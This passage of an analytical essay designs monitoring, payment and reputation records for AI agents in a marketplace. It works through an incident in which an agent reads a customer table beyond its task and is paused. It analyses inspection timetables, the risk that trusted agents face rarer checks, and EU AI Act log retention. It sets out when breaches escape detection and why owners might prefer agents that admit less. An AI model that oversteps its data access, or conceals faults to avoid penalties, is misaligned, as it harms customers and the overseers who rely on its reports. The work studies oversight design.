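| Function | What is recorded | How fast | Share of jobs | Standard of proof | Who may see it | How long it is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Access log, comparison with the snapshot, verdict on each term | By each term's deadline | All | Above 71% to refuse payment, using the evidence named in the contract | A, B and an arbitrator | 1 year, or until a dispute ends |
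| Failure detection | Row counts, tool results, messages between B and C, B's admissions | Seconds for automatic checks, a day for a trial purchase | All for automatic checks, at least 10% for thorough ones | Any suspicion worth the cost of a look | A, and an arbitrator if needed | 90 days |
| Intervention | Risky commands, refusals, pauses and who ordered them | Within 2 seconds | All | Above 0.5% to pause | A's monitor and the reviewer on duty; B learns of the pause | 1 year |
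| Performance data | B's unaided result, repairs, difficulty, agent version, chance of selection | Within weeks | A random 10%, plus suspicious jobs | No threshold, only probabilities | A; B's owner sees B's results | 2 years, without personal data |
| Reputation | Final verdicts, number of jobs, failure rate from random checks | Every ten jobs, with severe incidents at once | All final verdicts | Above 80% for a lasting mark, 5% for a temporary notice | Everyone | 3 years, with less weight each year |

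Two details preserve the benefits of keeping the purposes separate. The program that pauses B monitors the database directly, so it still works when the event record is down. Only A and any arbitrator can see B's admissions, although other shops may receive warnings based on them that leave out B's name.

### A failed transfer from alarm to public score

At minute 25, the new database has stopped growing at 4,000 records, and B's login has just read 40 rows of a customer table. The monitor estimates a 60% chance that B has broken the customer-data term. That is far more than A needs to justify a pause, so the program stops B two seconds later and withdraws the access A had issued to C. A 60% chance isn't enough to refuse payment or leave a lasting public mark. But a leak could harm the next shop as much as losing its catalogue would, so the marketplace posts a temporary notice that an incident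 is under investigation.

A person reviews the case by minute 30 and finds that the source had started returning empty batches and that B had searched the customer table for the missing supplier names. The reviewer is now 97% sure of the breach and gives the rest of the job to D, the replacement agent from the earlier example. D moves the last 6,000 records by minute 54, so the retailer gets its catalogue on time.

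The payment program then reads the access log, which the parties had agreed to use as evidence. The program records the customer-data term as Violated, so B forfeits the $200. It records the deletion term as Fulfilled because B deleted nothing, and the transfer term as NotDetermined for B because A stopped the transfer and D finished it.

The performance record credits B with 4,000 records and D with 6,000, so the rescue doesn't hide B's result. It lists B's run as stopped, not failed, because B might have recovered. It also shows that an alarm alerted A to the job, so that A doesn't mix it with the random sample when estimating B's failure rate. The marketplace replaces the temporary notice with a lasting mark for the breach, and the verdict enters B's score with the next batch of ten jobs. The public entry identifies the broken term but not the customer table or the retailer.

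Suppose that three weeks later B's owner proves that one of the retailer's engineers had borrowed B's login to run the query. A adds a correction to the original entry, and the programs that relied on it re-evaluate the verdict, the payment and the score. A shared record is most useful in this situation, but the example also shows its main danger, because one wrong entry led to all of those decisions, and correcting it won't return the jobs that B lost in the meantime.

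### Scheduled checks and surprise checks

The thorough checks in the table give B's owner a reason to do careful work and let A learn how good B currently is. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) shows that different timetables suit these two purposes.

In the model, a regulator pays for inspections and publishes the results, and a firm earns more when its reputation is better. The firm's quality is either high or low, and it changes at random moments. The more effort the firm makes, the more likely quality is to be high after a change. For B, each change could be a new version, which is more likely to be good if B's owner tests it carefully.

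Let λ be the number of new versions a month, *r* the monthly rate at which the owner discounts future income, and *k* the cost of careful testing as a share of the income that a perfect reputation brings. Careful testing pays if, at every moment,

the average of e^(−(r + λ) × months until the next check) ≥ z, where z = k × (r + λ) ÷ λ

The left side is small when the next check is far away. The owner cares less about distant income, and another new version may replace today's good one before anybody looks. Solving for the cheapest timetable of each kind gives

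longest gap between scheduled checks = ln(1 ÷ z) ÷ (r + λ)

lowest monthly rate of random checks = (r + λ) × z ÷ (1 − z)

Suppose B gets a new version about every four months (λ = 0.24), *r* is 0.01 and *k* is 0.24, so *z* is 0.25. Scheduled checks must then come every 5.5 months, but random checks only every 12 months on average. B's owner has the least reason to be careful just after a scheduled check, when it knows nobody will look for months. Scheduled checks must be frequent enough to motivate the owner even then, which makes them more frequent than necessary for the rest of the period. With random checks, the chance of a check tomorrow is always the same. If A wants only to motivate B's owner, it therefore needs the fewest checks when they are random.

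Random checks are less efficient for gathering information. If careful testing makes 80% of new versions good, the chance that B has become bad is about 1% one week after a good result and 15% after 5.5 months. A random check can fall in that first week, when A would learn almost nothing from it. Scheduled reviews are best when the information is valuable, checks take few resources and careful work takes the agent little effort. Varas and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which undergo certain checks every 400 to 600 flight hours.

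When both purposes matter, the best policy is either a fixed schedule or a combination. In the combination, A does not check an agent for a fixed time after each inspection, then inspects some agents exactly when that time ends and checks the rest at random at a constant rate. With B's numbers and a three-month break, A would inspect 37% of agents at month three and about 8% of the others in each later month. The average time between inspections of an agent would be 10.5 months. A would make slightly more checks than under the random policy, but would not waste any on agents inspected in the previous three months.

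Varas and colleagues cite a field experiment in which companies subject to random safety inspections had 9.4% fewer injuries than uninspected ones. This is some evidence for surprise inspections, but it doesn't show that they work better than scheduled ones, because the experiment compared random inspections only with no inspections.

The model also assumes that every inspection reveals the true quality, that the regulator keeps to its announced policy, and that reputation is the agent's only incentive. But AI monitors make mistakes, and B risks its fee as well as its reputation. Varas and colleagues expect limited fines to favour scheduled inspections. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) also finds scheduled inspections best in a model where the agent can report its own breaches, with inspections suspended while the agent admits to a breach. A marketplace with bonds and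 a protected way for agents to admit breaches might therefore need fewer surprise inspections than B's numbers imply.

None of this applies to the automatic checks that guard against early deletion, which run on every job.

### Checking trusted agents less

Tomašev and colleagues propose that a delegator devote fewer resources to monitoring agents it trusts. Agents with a low reputation would face mandatory oversight and limits on the value of their transactions, while those with a high reputation would work with minimal intervention. School inspection in the UK is a precedent. According to Varas and colleagues, inspectors there have visited outstanding schools every five years and inadequate ones every two.

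In a theoretical paper, *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, Wong (2022) finds that the best monitoring becomes less frequent but more precise as long as no bad news arrives, and that bad news leads to immediate dismissal. This supports giving trusted agents fewer but better checks and responding strongly to any problems found.

The danger is that a good record leads to fewer checks, so A's information gets older and abuse becomes safer and more profitable. In the earlier example, B's owner gained $40 from a breach and lost $500 if A proved it, so A had to check 10% of jobs to deter breaches. If A trusts B enough to check only 2%, the expected loss from a breach falls to 0.02 × 0.8 × $500 = $8, well below the $40 gain. Trust also brings larger jobs. If the gain rises to $200 and the loss to $1,000, A has to check 25% of jobs, the same share as before B had a reputation to lose.

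Fewer checks also delay the discovery of honest decline. In the earlier example where a cheaper model raised B's failure rate from 5% to 40%, suppose each check catches 80% of failures:

| Share of jobs checked | Average number of jobs until A catches a failure | Extra failures by then |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13 | 4 |
| 10% | 31 | 11 |
| 2% | 156 | 55 |

Even then, one failure doesn't prove that B has got worse, so A would probably need longer to react.

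The loop is worst if the marketplace counts unchecked jobs as successes. If only 2% of jobs are checked, an agent that fails 40% of its jobs would have a recorded success rate of 99.4%, which would seem to justify checking it even less.

A minimum rate of random checks breaks this part of the loop, as long as the marketplace estimates B's failure rate from the checked jobs alone. It also guarantees some fresh information about every agent. But a flat minimum doesn't remove the incentive to abuse trust. With a 5% minimum and a $1,000 loss, the expected cost of a breach is $40, so any larger gain would still tempt B's owner. So the minimum has to rise with the value at stake, or A has to limit what it entrusts to B or ask for a larger bond.

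Someone other than the individual delegator should probably set the minimum level of monitoring. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents in a competitive market may skip expensive safety checks to win on price or speed. They want mandatory verification for certain kinds of task, such as financial transactions and work with health data. They also suggest automatically withdrawing an agent's access when its reputation suddenly drops. That safeguard also depends on the minimum, because an agent's reputation can't drop until somebody checks its work.

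If A trusts B, A can reasonably reduce expensive checks on work that A can redo. But A should keep running a program that can act within two seconds to stop B from deleting a $10,000 catalogue, because the program costs little and even a careful agent can make that mistake once.

### Retention and the EU AI Act

Each use also requires keeping the record for a different length of time. A pause requires it for seconds, a dispute may require it for a year, and performance data remains useful for as long as B runs the same version. Deleting everything early is better for privacy.

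The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, follow the system after it goes on the market and monitor its operation, so one log must serve several purposes. Companies that provide or use these systems must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

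These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products.

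Moving a shop's catalogue would probably not count as high-risk. But if the retailer used a similar design for an agent that screens job applicants, the table's 90 days for failure detection would be too short.

The company must keep the log for at least six months, but it can't keep any personal data in the log for as long as it likes. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that, apart from two listed exceptions, the amended Act leaves EU data protection law unaffected. That law requires companies to delete or anonymise personal data they no longer need. Leaving the contents of rows out of the event record makes it easier to comply with both laws. The retailer can then keep the entry showing that B read 40 rows without keeping another copy of 40 customers' addresses.

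### Conflicts the design removes and conflicts it prices

The design removes the conflict over thresholds, as long as the monitor's probabilities are accurate. It removes most of the masking, because the record separates B's work from D's. It also prevents contradictory accounts of the same event. Once the record exists, these improvements should take little effort to add, because they mainly require extra fields and reading rules.

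For the other conflicts, somebody still has to pay:

| Conflict | Partial remedy | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties discourage admissions | A smaller penalty for faults that B reports | About $140 of the $200 fee per admission in the earlier example, and less reason for care |
| Proof exposes private data | Leave the contents of rows out of the record | Slower disputes, some of which nobody can settle |
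| One record can fail for every use | A separate program to pause B | A second system to run and test |
| Trust makes information stale | A minimum rate of random checks | $2.50 a job, if A checks 10% of jobs at $25 each |
| Fair scores take time | Publish every ten jobs | Some shops hire a failing agent before the update |

The harm to B from being candid is the hardest to limit, because rules about who can read the monitoring data can't control how A uses what it has learned. A has to read B's admission at minute 20 to save the pictures. Even if A waives the penalty and keeps the admission out of the public score, it can still hire another agent next time. If B's owner expects that, the owner may prefer a version of B that admits less.
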